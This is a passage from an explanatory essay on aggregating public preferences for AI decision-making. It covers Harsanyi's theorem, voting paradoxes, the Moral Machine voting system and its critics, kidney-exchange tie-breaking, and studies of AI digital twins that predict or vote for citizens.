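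The economist John Harsanyi argued that adding up people's utilities was the right method. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he used the kind of utilities that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had derived from people's attitudes to gambles. Suppose a resident is indifferent between getting the buses for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of the clinic and a 60% chance of the rebate. On a scale where the rebate is 0 and the clinic is 1, her utility for the buses is 0.4.

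Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, in the compact form that Mongin (1994) gives, needs two assumptions. Every individual, and also the planner who decides for them, must rank gambles by their expected utility. And whenever all the individuals are indifferent between two options, the planner must be indifferent too. The planner's utility is then a weighted sum of theirs:

*u* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *b*

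A case with two people shows how the assumptions force this result. Plan X gives the first person a utility of 1 and the second 0, plan Y does the reverse, and plan Z gives each of them 0.5. Tossing a coin between X and Y also gives each an expected utility of 0.5, so both people are indifferent between the toss and Z, and the planner must be too. But a planner who follows expected utility values the toss at the average of X and Y. Z therefore can't be better than both X and Y, even though it is the only plan that gives both people something. Anyone who cares about equality has a reason to reject the second assumption, because even if both people are indifferent before the toss, it is certain to leave one of them with nothing.

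Even someone who accepts both assumptions gets no help with the weights. The theorem is compatible with counting an east-sider once or three times.

Amartya Sen raised a deeper objection in 1977 and again in 1986. Harsanyi's utilities represent how people rank gambles, and they need not measure how well people's lives go. Suppose two people are so cautious that each considers a guaranteed well-being of 25 as good as an even chance of 100 or 0. The square root of well-being can then serve as their utility, since √25 = 5 is the average of √100 = 10 and √0 = 0. One policy gives the first person a well-being of 100 and the second 0, and another gives each of them 36. A utilitarian, who wants the largest total of well-being, picks the first policy by 100 to 72. But Harsanyi's sum of utilities, with equal weights, is higher for the second policy, by 12 to 10. So the theorem may be sound and still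 not be a defence of utilitarianism. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that the philosopher John Broome calls this general worry "the standard objection".

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend Harsanyi by starting from a utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes. They assume that this ranking extends to gambles in a way that satisfies the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem, and conclude that his formula then gives a weighted version of the utilitarian sum. This links the theorem to well-being again, but only for readers who already accept that well-being can be added up.

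The dispute matters to AI designers because the theorem can look like a proof of what an AI should maximize. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, relates the theorem to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they were wiser. The post treats the axioms as much more secure than the intuition that equality matters, and advises designers to drop the intuition if the two conflict. The coin toss is a reason to hesitate, because it shows that the intuition conflicts with an axiom but not that the axiom should win.

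### Voting on reasons

Perhaps the city should collect moral judgements instead of scores. Suppose three councillors agree that the city owes the east side a clinic if and only if it promised one and such a promise would still bind it. Their judgements are as follows.

| | The city promised a clinic | Such a promise still binds | The city owes the east side a clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | yes | yes | yes |
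| Jon | yes | no | no |
| Kay | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each councillor is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Legal scholars first noticed the pattern in courts with several judges. The general problem is known as the *discursive dilemma*, and Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that it extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual judgements, treat all people and all propositions alike, and always produce consistent collective judgements.

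The city owes the clinic if the council votes on the premises and deduces the conclusion, but not if it votes only on the conclusion. Voting on the premises lets the council give reasons that a majority accepts, but it overrules two of the three councillors on the conclusion, which decides where the money goes. Voting only on the conclusion respects their verdict but leaves the council with no agreed explanation to give the east side. List adds that people can disagree about which propositions are the premises, so whoever decides which ones count as premises may determine the outcome.

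Designing an app to ask only "clinic or buses?" means choosing to have people vote on conclusions rather than on the reasons for them. The app's records won't show any inconsistency between the majority's reasons and its decision, because they don't include reasons.

### When misreporting pays

So far we have assumed that the city knows everyone's true preferences. In reality, it has to get them from people who care about the result. In the earlier committee example, the clinic beat the buses by 8 to 7 under the Borda count. The two bus supporters could pretend to prefer the rebate to the clinic, which would take 2 points from the clinic and let the buses win by 7 to 6.

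The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973) and the economist Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that better design can't remove every such opportunity. If a rule doesn't use chance and can pick any of three or more options, then either one person is a dictator or somebody will sometimes do better by misreporting. Scores are even easier to exploit than rankings. If Dana's two opponents each claim to value B at 10 instead of 4, B wins by 20 to 10. If everybody exaggerates as far as a 0–10 scale allows, adding up the scores for two options gives the same result as a simple majority vote, and the system loses the information about strength of feeling that it was built to collect.

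One response is to infer preferences from behaviour, which is harder to fake than answers to questions. But once residents know that bus journeys determine budgets, they can change how they travel to influence the result. A neighbourhood association that wants more buses can ask its members to ride a few extra stops each week, and a resident who drives to work has a reason to take the bus during the month when the city counts journeys. Gibbard's proof covers this case too, because it applies to any procedure that turns people's actions into an outcome, whether ballots or bus rides. Observation makes misreporting harder, which probably reduces it, but gives an advantage to the people who can most easily change their behaviour.

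The city could keep the formula secret so that nobody knows which behaviour to fake. But residents could then no longer inspect its weights, which is one of the main attractions of using an algorithm.

Some people may still report their preferences honestly, since a successful misreport often depends on knowing roughly how others will vote, and one person among 100,000 rarely changes a result. Organised groups have a better chance. They can also try to change which people the system counts or what those people value, as *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) points out.

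### Preferences about other people's lives

Honest reports can cause a different problem when people have preferences about each other's private lives. In Sen's standard example from 1970, two men might read a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. One, a prude, would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, because he thinks it would do the prude good, and his second choice is to read it himself.

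Suppose a system respects each man's right to decide what he reads. The prude decides between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, and he chooses nobody reading it. The other man decides between reading it himself and nobody reading it, and he chooses to read it. But both men prefer the prude reading the book to the other man reading it, so a system that follows unanimous preferences must rank the first above the second. The three comparisons then form a cycle.

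The two men could sign a contract requiring the prude to read the book, but somebody would have to check that he did. To avoid this, the designer could protect private reading with a constraint, but the system would then sometimes choose an outcome that both men like less. The designer could instead exclude preferences about other people's reading, but would then have to decide which preferences are none of a person's business. A west-sider's wish for the east side to have a clinic is also a preference about other people's lives, and most people would want the city to count it.

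### How debate can help

Public debate may make aggregation easier. John Dryzek and Christian List argued in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* (2003) that debate can help create the conditions under which voting works well, so the impossibility results show that democracy needs deliberation, not that it is incoherent. Miller had already suggested in *Deliberative democracy and social choice* (1992) that discussion tends to make preferences *single-peaked*, meaning that the options can be placed in one left-to-right order such that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction.

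Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe agree after a discussion that the real issue is how far the money should go to the people who are worst off. They place the clinic at one end, the rebate at the other and the buses in between. Chloe still wants the rebate most, but she now sees the buses as closer to it than the clinic is, so she ranks them second. The buses then beat the clinic with the votes of Ben and Chloe, and beat the rebate with the votes of Ana and Ben. All three still have different favourites, but the cycle is gone. When preferences are single-peaked, majority voting picks the favourite of the voter in the middle, and nobody can gain by misreporting.

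List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether debate has this effect using nine Deliberative Polls. In these polls, researchers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing papers and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups with trained moderators, question panels of experts and policy makers, and answer the original questions again. The polls covered thirteen issues, with between 132 and 343 people each. Six of the nine polls were about electricity in Texas. The others were about the Australian head of state, the British monarchy, and an airport and the sharing of tax revenue around New Haven, Connecticut.

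For each issue, the researchers found the left-to-right order of options that fitted the most participants' rankings, and recorded the share of participants it fitted. Across the thirteen issues, that share rose by an average of 10.1 percentage points during the poll.

| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average change in the share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | +14.1 points | New Haven tax sharing: 51.5% to 80.3% |
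| Moderate | 3 | +11.6 points | Goals for one Texas utility: 23.7% to 36.2% |
| High | 3 | −0.6 points | Australian head of state: 82.8% to 77.6% |

An index of agreement on first choices rose on only four issues and fell on average, so participants weren't simply coming round to the same opinion. They seem instead to have agreed more about what the disagreement was. Learning may have played a part. On the ten issues with enough factual questions, the share rose by 14.7 points among those who knew more at the end and by 5.2 points among the rest. This suggests that people weren't just copying politicians, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. In New Haven, half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half started with tax. The share on tax sharing rose mostly while each group was discussing tax, which makes it more likely that discussion caused the rise.

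The weekends didn't remove any cycles, because on every issue one option already beat or tied with all the others before the discussion. The evidence is that debate makes cycles less likely, but they were probably unlikely anyway. The effect was also missing on the three issues that had received the most public attention, where preferences were already more orderly. The moral disputes that divide a city may well resemble those issues. A moderated weekend also doesn't show what happens in a whole electorate. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (Rafiee Rad and Roy, 2021) reports computer simulations in which discussion tended to create incoherent group preferences when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions.

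More important for a system that measures preferences without debate, the option that won majority comparisons before the weekend no longer won afterwards on eight of the polls' thirteen issues. Australian participants arrived favouring a directly elected president and left favouring one appointed by parliament. People from the original sample who had stayed at home still favoured direct election when the researchers interviewed them again. A system that measured the participants' preferences perfectly would therefore have chosen a directly elected president before the weekend and a parliamentary appointee after it.

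Debate can cause problems when a vote follows. Suppose ten councillors each vote for one option. Five vote for the buses, four for the rebate and one for the clinic, and the clinic's supporter likes the buses second and the rebate least. If she persuades two bus supporters to switch to the clinic, the rebate wins with four votes to three for each of the others, which is her worst outcome. Adachi, Chung and Kurihara (2023), in *(The Impossibility of) Deliberation-Consistent Social Choice*, prove that no voting rule can rule out such harm to successful persuaders while also respecting unanimous preferences and denying any one person an excessive veto. People can also lie in a debate. In the game-theoretic models that List reviews, people who share a goal do best by telling each other what they know, but people with different goals may not.

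### Choosing a rule

Debate can make the preferences easier to combine, but it doesn't make any of these rules the correct one. List concludes that no single aggregation rule is best, and that different compromises suit different situations. The system also can't take the rule from the public's aggregate values, because, as Baum points out, that would be circular, like using a poll to decide how much an east-side score should count.

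The decision is therefore about fairness, and people can argue about it like any other moral question. If the city adds up raw scores, a few people with a great deal at stake can outweigh many with little, whereas rescaling the scores gives everyone equal influence whatever they stand to lose. The city could at least choose the rule before it collects any scores, so that nobody can pick it after seeing which option wins under each. That would work best the first time, because by the third or fourth budget most residents would know which rule favoured their side of town.

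## The Moral Machine voting system, step by step

In June 2016 researchers at the MIT Media Lab opened a website called the Moral Machine. Visitors chose what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do when each of its two options would kill a different group of people or animals. Some of the researchers then joined computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University to build a system that would use the visitors' answers to make such choices automatically.

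In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues argue that a machine can make ethical decisions by aggregating people's opinions about particular dilemmas, even though philosophers have debated ethical principles for centuries without agreeing on them.

### From clicks to a decision

The system works in four steps.

1. **Collect comparisons.** The researchers used 18,254,285 choices between two outcomes, made by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 choices each. They described every outcome with 23 numbers. Twenty of these count the victims of each type, such as girls, old men, male executives, homeless people and dogs. The others record the total number of victims, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.

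2. **Fit a model to each person.** As in the kidney surveys, an outcome's score μ is a weighted sum of its features, here the 23 numbers, and the model adds random noise. In the version that the researchers used, named after Louis Thurstone and Frederick Mosteller,

   P(a preferred to b) = Φ(μa − μb)

   where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If two outcomes have equal scores, the person picks each half the time. If *a* is ahead by 1, she picks it 84% of the time. Software looks for the weights that make her actual answers most probable.

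3. **Average the models.** The system adds up everyone's weights and divides by the number of people. A car with failing brakes has no time to consult 1.3 million models, but it can use one.

4. **Choose.** In an emergency, the car scores the available outcomes with the averaged weights and picks the highest.

Suppose the averaged weights were −0.5 for each person killed and a further −0.4 for each child. Killing two adults would score −1.0 and killing one child −0.9, so the car would kill the child. The car would make this choice every time, even though under the averaged model a random member of the public would make it only 54% of the time, since Φ(0.1) = 0.54.

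### Why the voting rule stops mattering

The fourth step would normally require choosing a voting rule, but the paper's Theorem 4.1 makes that choice unnecessary. It covers every rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for rising in people's rankings. Under the Thurstone–Mosteller model, all such rules, including plurality and the Borda count, place the option with the highest μ first, alone or in a tie.

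The proof compares rankings in pairs. If μa is higher than μb, any complete ranking that puts *a* above *b* is at least as probable as the same ranking with the two swapped, because the noise is the same size for every option. A rule could therefore accept *b* and reject *a* only if it treated options differently by name or counted support against an option. Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that removing a losing option never changes the Borda count's result in this setting, although it can in others.

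Arrow's theorem still holds, but the averaged model can't produce the patterns of preference that cause problems for voting rules. After the third step, the model treats all public disagreement as random variation around a single ranking. The majority preferences of Ana, Ben and Chloe formed a circle, but averaging the three would produce one ranking, possibly with ties, that wouldn't show the circle. So the voting rule stops mattering only because the designers have already chosen to average, which is also an aggregation rule.

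### What the accuracy figures measure

The paper reports that the system is 98.2% accurate when the car has two options and 95.1% accurate when it has ten, based on 3,000 test dilemmas. Accuracy here means how often the averaged model picked the same winner as a Borda count of rankings sampled from the individual models. The results therefore show that averaging loses little compared with a slower count of the same models. Whether the decisions are right remains untested, because testing that would require agreed principles, which the system is meant to do without.

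The researchers couldn't check whether the individual models fit the real voters, so they tested the method on artificial voters whose true weights they knew. With 20 artificial voters, 10 features and five options, models fitted to 30 comparisons per voter led to the correct group winner 84.3% of the time. With 20 features, the figure fell to 74.6%. The real voters made about 14 comparisons each, and the real model has 23 features, so many of the individual models are probably poor.

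Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of this noise to cancel out across voters. Doubling the artificial voters to 40 raised the 84.3% to 89.3%, which is some evidence for this. But mistakes that come from a missing feature don't cancel. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, point out that visitors could follow a simple rule such as always letting the car go straight on. The website decided at random which group would die if the car went straight, and none of the 23 numbers records whether it swerves. The fitting software therefore couldn't distinguish someone who followed the rule perfectly from someone who clicked at random.

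### Two against one

Averaging can also overrule a majority. Suppose three people have the following scores for *a* over *b*, that is, μa − μb.

| | Score for *a* over *b* | Chance of choosing *a* |
|---|---|---|
| Lena | 0.2 | 58% |
| Marek | 0.2 | 58% |
| Nia | −1.0 | 16% |
| Average | −0.2 | 44% |

Lena and Marek both favour *a*, but the average score favours *b*, so the car picks *b*. The accuracy test combines the individual chances of choosing *a*, which average 44%, so *b* wins there too and the test records a success instead of revealing a problem.

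Nia's score of −1.0 means only that she would choose *b* in about 84% of such cases. It doesn't show that she feels more strongly than Lena, which might have justified the result. She might be applying a quick rule that she has hardly thought about, while Lena wavers because both outcomes horrify her. As with preferences inferred from clicks, the answers alone can't show how strongly people feel, so those who answer consistently have more influence on the average, whatever they have at stake.

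This influence has no natural limit when some set of weights fits all of a person's answers, because each doubling of those weights makes the answers more probable. With 23 weights and about 14 answers, such a set usually exists. The size of that person's scores then depends on when the software stops, or on a cap that a programmer chose.

### How often a minority wins

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) remove this problem in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* by giving everyone's list of weights the same overall size, and ask how a minority then fares. They imagine two groups, with everyone in a group holding the same view. Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow of length 1. If dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions, groups whose arrows are 90° apart disagree on half of all cases, and groups whose arrows are 120° apart disagree on two thirds.

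The averaged arrow lies between the two. Among the cases that the groups dispute, the share that the minority wins is

(angle between the average and the majority) ÷ (angle between the minority and the majority)

For truthful answers, this formula gives the following results.

| Share of all cases in dispute | Disputes won by a 10% minority | Disputes won by a 30% minority |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 9% | 28% |
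| Half | 7% | 26% |
| Two thirds | 5% | 21% |
| Five sixths | 2% | 13% |

Under averaging, the minority always wins a smaller share of disputes than its share of the population, and the gap grows as the groups disagree about more cases. A 10% minority, the size of the east side, would win one dispute in ten under a proportional system. If it disagreed with the majority about five cases in six, it would win about one dispute in forty under averaging.

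Strategic answers make the outcome worse for the minority. Suppose a 30% minority's arrow is 90° from the majority's. If both groups answer truthfully, the average is 23° from the majority's view. But if the majority reports an arrow 25° from its true view, in the direction away from the minority, the average matches the majority's true view. In this case the minority can't improve on its truthful answer, and it loses every dispute. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever neither group can gain by changing its answers. If the groups hold nearly opposite views and are close in size, one of them can always gain by changing its answers.

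They also argue informally that members of a group don't need to coordinate if each knows the size of the groups and the direction of the average. Visitors to the Moral Machine probably had little reason to manipulate it, since the website's original purpose was to study how people judge such cases. People would have a reason to manipulate a survey that was going to be used to program their cars.

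Two groups with uniform opinions are a drastic simplification, and in Nia's case the minority won because her scores were larger than the others'. So how a minority fares under averaging depends on a choice about the size of people's weights, and that choice has little to do with fairness.

One alternative Feffer and colleagues consider is to take the median of each weight instead of the mean, but the majority then wins every dispute even if everyone is honest. Another is to draw one person at random and follow that person's weights. A 30% minority then wins 30% of the disputes on average and nobody has a reason to lie, but a lottery decides life-and-death policy. Feffer and colleagues conclude that such systems may also need ways for people with conflicting values to communicate and debate.

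### A survey and a commission on the same question

By 2018 the website had collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Awad and colleagues found strong preferences in the worldwide data for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. Respondents also showed weaker but clear preferences for sparing women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

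The preference for sparing high-status people was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. The researchers suggest that regularly encountering inequality may shape people's moral preferences. If so, a car programmed with the average preferences would reproduce existing inequality in decisions about who dies.

While the website was running, Germany tried a different method. Its transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017). A former constitutional judge chaired the 14-member commission, which included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, a consumer advocate and managers from two carmakers. The full commission met five times, and members heard outside experts, rode in test vehicles and published 20 rules.

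Under Rule 7, cars should put human life before animals, which matches the survey results. Rule 9 strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features" in an unavoidable accident, and gives age, gender and physical or mental constitution as examples. The examples don't include social status, but the ban presumably covers it.

The commission drew on a 2006 judgment on an aviation security law, in which Germany's constitutional court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this would reduce them to mere instruments. The members thought a car might still be programmed to minimise the number of victims, if the programming lowers the risk to every road user equally. Before anyone knows who will be in the accident, such a rule is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later harms. They compared it to compulsory vaccination, which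 harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance. But they refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several, and they failed to agree on what it should do when several people are already in immediate danger and it can't save them all.

A preference for the young seems to fail the equal-risk test, because it moves risk from children to pensioners. A defender could answer that everybody is young once, so the rule might benefit everyone over a lifetime. The commission gave reasons that people can answer in this way, whereas a gap of 49 points contains no argument for an opponent to dispute. The commission was still no substitute for public debate, since a minister chose its members and most citizens had no part in it. In August 2017, the federal government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical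 rules for automated driving* (2017).

The two methods also treat objectors differently. Someone who thinks that age should never count gets an age weight of zero in the voting system, but averaging can't turn that view into a constraint, however many people hold it. If 99 people in 100 hold it and one slightly favours the young, the average is slightly above zero, and the car spares the young whenever everything else is equal.

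Awad and colleagues don't claim that governments must follow the survey. Their sample was self-selected, and they say policymakers should not treat the results as the final word on what societies prefer. But they warn that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and will face a backlash when a car kills a child.

### Philosophers' objections

The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques objected to the question itself in *Why the Moral Machine Is a Monster* (2019). Visitors to the website choose what one car should do in one accident, but programming a fleet means adopting a policy. Someone might spare a child over an old man in a single case and still reject a rule that puts every old person at greater risk when crossing a road. Averaging the visitors' answers into weights produced a policy that nobody had asked them to judge.

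The bioethicist John Harris, in *The Immoral Machine* (2020), denied that popular agreement can give anyone moral permission to program cars to kill particular kinds of people. Awad and colleagues had already partly conceded this in the original article, writing that public preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy". They think officials need to know those preferences because people may otherwise refuse to buy self-driving cars or tolerate them on the roads. This is a good reason to run the survey, but it concerns what people will accept, so it gives little support to a system that treats the survey's average as the decision.

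In *The Dark Side of the 'Moral Machine'* (2021), Hubert Etienne criticized the voting system as well as the survey. He argued that it is a fallacy to apply methods for aggregating preferences to ethical decisions, and that the experiment had narrowed the ethics of self-driving cars to crash dilemmas, neglecting other moral problems. Noothigattu and colleagues had defended aggregation as an approximation for cases where no agreed principles exist, and had cited the hope that individual moral mistakes would cancel out when votes were combined. That may work for odd opinions that few people share, but a widespread preference for executives over homeless people would remain in the result.

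The system's designers have a better answer to the charge that it would override the law: they intended the car to use the vote only after every technical way of avoiding the dilemma had failed and legal constraints had not settled what to do. They hoped that others would add more ethical and legal principles over time, with the vote deciding whatever these left open. But Germany's Rule 9 applies to the same unavoidable accidents that the vote is meant to decide. To obey it, the system would have to discard most of its 20 character types and decide using little more than the number of people, where they were and whether they were crossing legally. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that their choice of features is contentious, and ask whether gender and profession should count at all.

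### From cars to food and kidneys

No carmaker appears to have put the averaged weights into a vehicle. Researchers still use the data to study opinion. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, for example, uses the answers of 51,122 visitors to measure support for different ethical theories. Some writers on self-driving cars now favour a "hybrid" of lay intuitions and expert judgement, according to *Goodness behind a wheel*.

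Several of the voting system's designers worked on a version for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that chooses which of several hundred organisations receives each food donation. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 comparisons each, and the models of these voters predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. The voters knew the work and would see the results, so some of the objections to an anonymous online game don't apply, but somebody still had to decide who counted as a voter.

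A related project concerned kidney exchange, in which patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible swap donors. An algorithm searches for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and several sets often tie. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) describes how Freedman and four colleagues had earlier used public opinion to break such ties. They asked 100 people online which characteristics ought to matter, then asked another 289 to choose between fictional patients. They pooled all the answers to calculate one weight for each type of patient.

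| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Skin cancer in remission | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | no | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | yes | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | no | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | no | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | yes | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | yes | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | no | 0.012 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | yes | 0.003 |

The weights come from the Bradley–Terry model, in a form where the chance of choosing one patient over another is her weight divided by the sum of both. Between two healthy 30-year-olds, one who rarely drinks and one who drinks heavily, the chance of choosing the first is 1 ÷ 1.103, or about 91%. The tie-breaking algorithm, however, adds the weights as if they measured how much good each transplant does. Noothigattu and colleagues object that society doesn't necessarily value a young patient nine times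 as much as an old one just because people prefer the young patient 90% of the time. Their own system is open to a similar objection, since it averages scores that also come from how often people chose each option.

In a simulated exchange, the weights led the algorithm to match significantly more patients with high weights and fewer with low ones. If a light drinker and a heavy drinker were tied and otherwise alike, the algorithm would always choose the light drinker, although some participants had preferred the heavy drinker.

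Freedman therefore replaced the fixed weights with a range of possible weights fitted to the same answers. Her algorithm draws a new set at random whenever a patient and donor join the exchange, much as if a random member of the public set that donor's priorities. In simulations of five years of daily matching, the patients who received kidneys ranked higher on average under the weights drawn for their donors than they did when the algorithm used fixed weights or none. The total number of transplants did not fall. A heavy drinker now sometimes wins a tie, but the result depends partly on a random draw that neither patient can see or contest.

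## AI systems that predict or speak for citizens

The Moral Machine's voting system fitted a model to each visitor and then averaged the models into one. Other designs keep a separate model for each citizen and let it act for her. In the most ambitious designs, the software votes in her place. In others, it interviews her and then argues her case with other people's software, or it only helps a group write down what its members agree on.

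### Twins that vote

Voters in an election have to choose a whole programme, so someone who likes a party's health policy but dislikes its tax policy can't express that on a ballot. She could if every proposal had its own referendum, but hardly anyone has time to study hundreds of proposals a year. Hidalgo proposes *augmented democracy*, which his website *Augmented Democracy* describes as using digital twins to let people take part directly in a large volume of decisions. A digital twin is a software model of one person. It would learn from her data how she decides, read every proposal and vote as she would have.

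People could keep some control over their twins. A contributor to the Canton of Geneva's consultation *What role should artificial intelligence play in democratic processes?* suggests that the twin should message its owner before each vote, explaining how to vote and why, and that the owner should be able to correct it at any time. If the messages came every day, though, many people would probably stop reading them.

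### A test with Brazilian volunteers

During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, a website called Brazucracia showed volunteers pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro, and asked which they preferred. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) used the answers to test how well language models predict such choices. The data cover 267 people, 67 proposals and 8,719 choices, or about 33 per person. Since 67 proposals form 2,211 possible pairs, each person answered about 1.5% of them on average, and a model acting for that person would have to predict the rest.

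The researchers trained six models on the choices of half the participants and on personal details such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation. They then used the models to predict the other half's choices from the same kinds of details. The main test therefore measured how well a model can guess a stranger's choices from her description. It did not test a twin that had learned from her past choices.

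The best model, Llama 2, was right 76.7% of the time, and three others about 70%. BERT, an older and smaller model, was right 50.8% of the time, about the same as chance. Gudiño and colleagues also compared the six models with a party-line rule, which assumes that left-wing participants always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. For left-wing participants and Lula's proposals, every model was at least 80% accurate, compared with 71% for the rule. When both proposals came from the same candidate, the rule makes no prediction, but the models were right 65% to 77% of the time.

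The models had therefore learned something besides party loyalty, though perhaps mostly which proposals are popular with everyone. When the researchers used the models to estimate the whole group's preferences, accuracy depended little on which personal details they included. A rule that always picks the more popular proposal would be another useful baseline.

Those group estimates are the study's more practical result. The researchers scored each proposal by its win rate:

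win rate = times people chose the proposal ÷ times it appeared in a pair

The researchers then checked how closely the win rates in a small sample matched those of all 267 people. A sample of 5%, or about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining participants raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, adding predictions raised the figure by only 7 to 10 percentage points. Predictions can therefore help a very small survey approximate the full group's results, at least among these volunteers, who were not a representative sample of Brazilians.

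Voting with twins is riskier, because they may be wrong about some groups more often than others. All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and people with a college education better than those without. Suppose 60% of the invented city's residents want the clinic, 40% want the buses, and their twins are right 75% of the time. If the twins are equally accurate for both sides, the clinic gets 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 25% = 55% of the votes and wins. But if they are right 90% of the time about bus supporters and 65% about clinic supporters, which is still 75% overall, the clinic gets 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 10% = 43% and loses.

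Gudiño and colleagues also found that swapping the order of the two proposals could change the models' predictions. They concluded that language models were not ready for a full augmented democracy.

### Newer twins and where they fail

The models in the Brazilian study are now old. In early 2026, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, to build twins of the members of its survey panel. Its *Methodology* (2026) describes three surveys, for which Pew created 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 twins. The twins answered the same questions as their human counterparts at about the same time.

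According to Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), the AI twins' results differed from the real survey results by an average of 12 percentage points across nearly 300 questions. On about 28% of questions, the average difference was more than 15 points.

| | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases | 60% | 62% |
| Abortion should be legal in all cases | 23% | 13% |
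| Abortion should be illegal in all cases | 11% | 0% |
| Republicans with a favourable view of Israel | 58% | 95% |
| Democrats who think billionaires are bad for the country | 45% | 86% |
| Can say which right the First Amendment guarantees | 52% | 98% |

On abortion, the twins reproduced the size of the majority almost exactly, but none of them would ban it in all cases, as one in nine Americans would. A system that only counted the two sides would not have detected this error. A system designed to identify positions people refuse to trade away, and treat them as constraints, would have missed this group. On nearly half the questions, at least one available answer attracted no twins. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98% of twins thought that China gains more than the United States from trade between the two countries, 56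 points above the real share.

On a subset of questions, GPT-5.1 made Americans look more extreme than they are, while Opus 4.6 made them look more moderate. A city that used AI twins to vote on its citizens' behalf could therefore change how the twins voted by switching models.

More information about each person might make these predictions more accurate. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each AI twin one person's answers to more than 500 questions, including personality and reasoning tests. They then ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people and their twins. To measure accuracy, they divided the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, which has a range of 6, a twin that answers 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. They also calculated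 the correlation between the two sets of answers, which shows whether people who give higher answers have twins that also do.

| What the answers were based on | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A language model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The same model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The same model with more than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

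The 500 answers barely improved accuracy over the 14 facts, although they helped the model tell people apart. This is possible because twins can be in the right order and still give the wrong answers, as when two people answer 2 and 4 and their twins answer 3 and 5.

Peng and colleagues calculate that their digital twins were about as informative for estimating average opinion as a random sample of ten people. The twins were also more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the people they modeled, a bias that would be a problem if such a system voted on how much to leave to algorithms.

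Earlier results were more encouraging. In one study that Peng and colleagues describe, digital twins based on two-hour interviews predicted people's answers to a standard survey 85% as accurately as those people reproduced their own answers later. That study's data are not public, so Peng and colleagues couldn't check how much the interviews overlapped with the survey. When they tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on their own data, the results did not improve.

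AI systems seem to predict people's answers to familiar questions more accurately. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that one system came within about 2 points of a real poll on Donald Trump's approval rating and on voting for Congress, but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight, which published the report, is a survey company with an interest in the answer, but Pew also found large errors. A choice between one clinic and one night bus service would be a new question in any city, so predictions about it may be less accurate.

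### Representatives that argue

An AI representative can ask a person what she thinks and then try to persuade others, whereas an AI twin that votes for her has to guess her views. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, tested such representatives in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. In their system, an AI representative interviews each person about a policy question. The representatives then hold a text discussion, with each sending one message per round. Another AI system, the Policy Writer, drafts the group's policy and revises it after each round.

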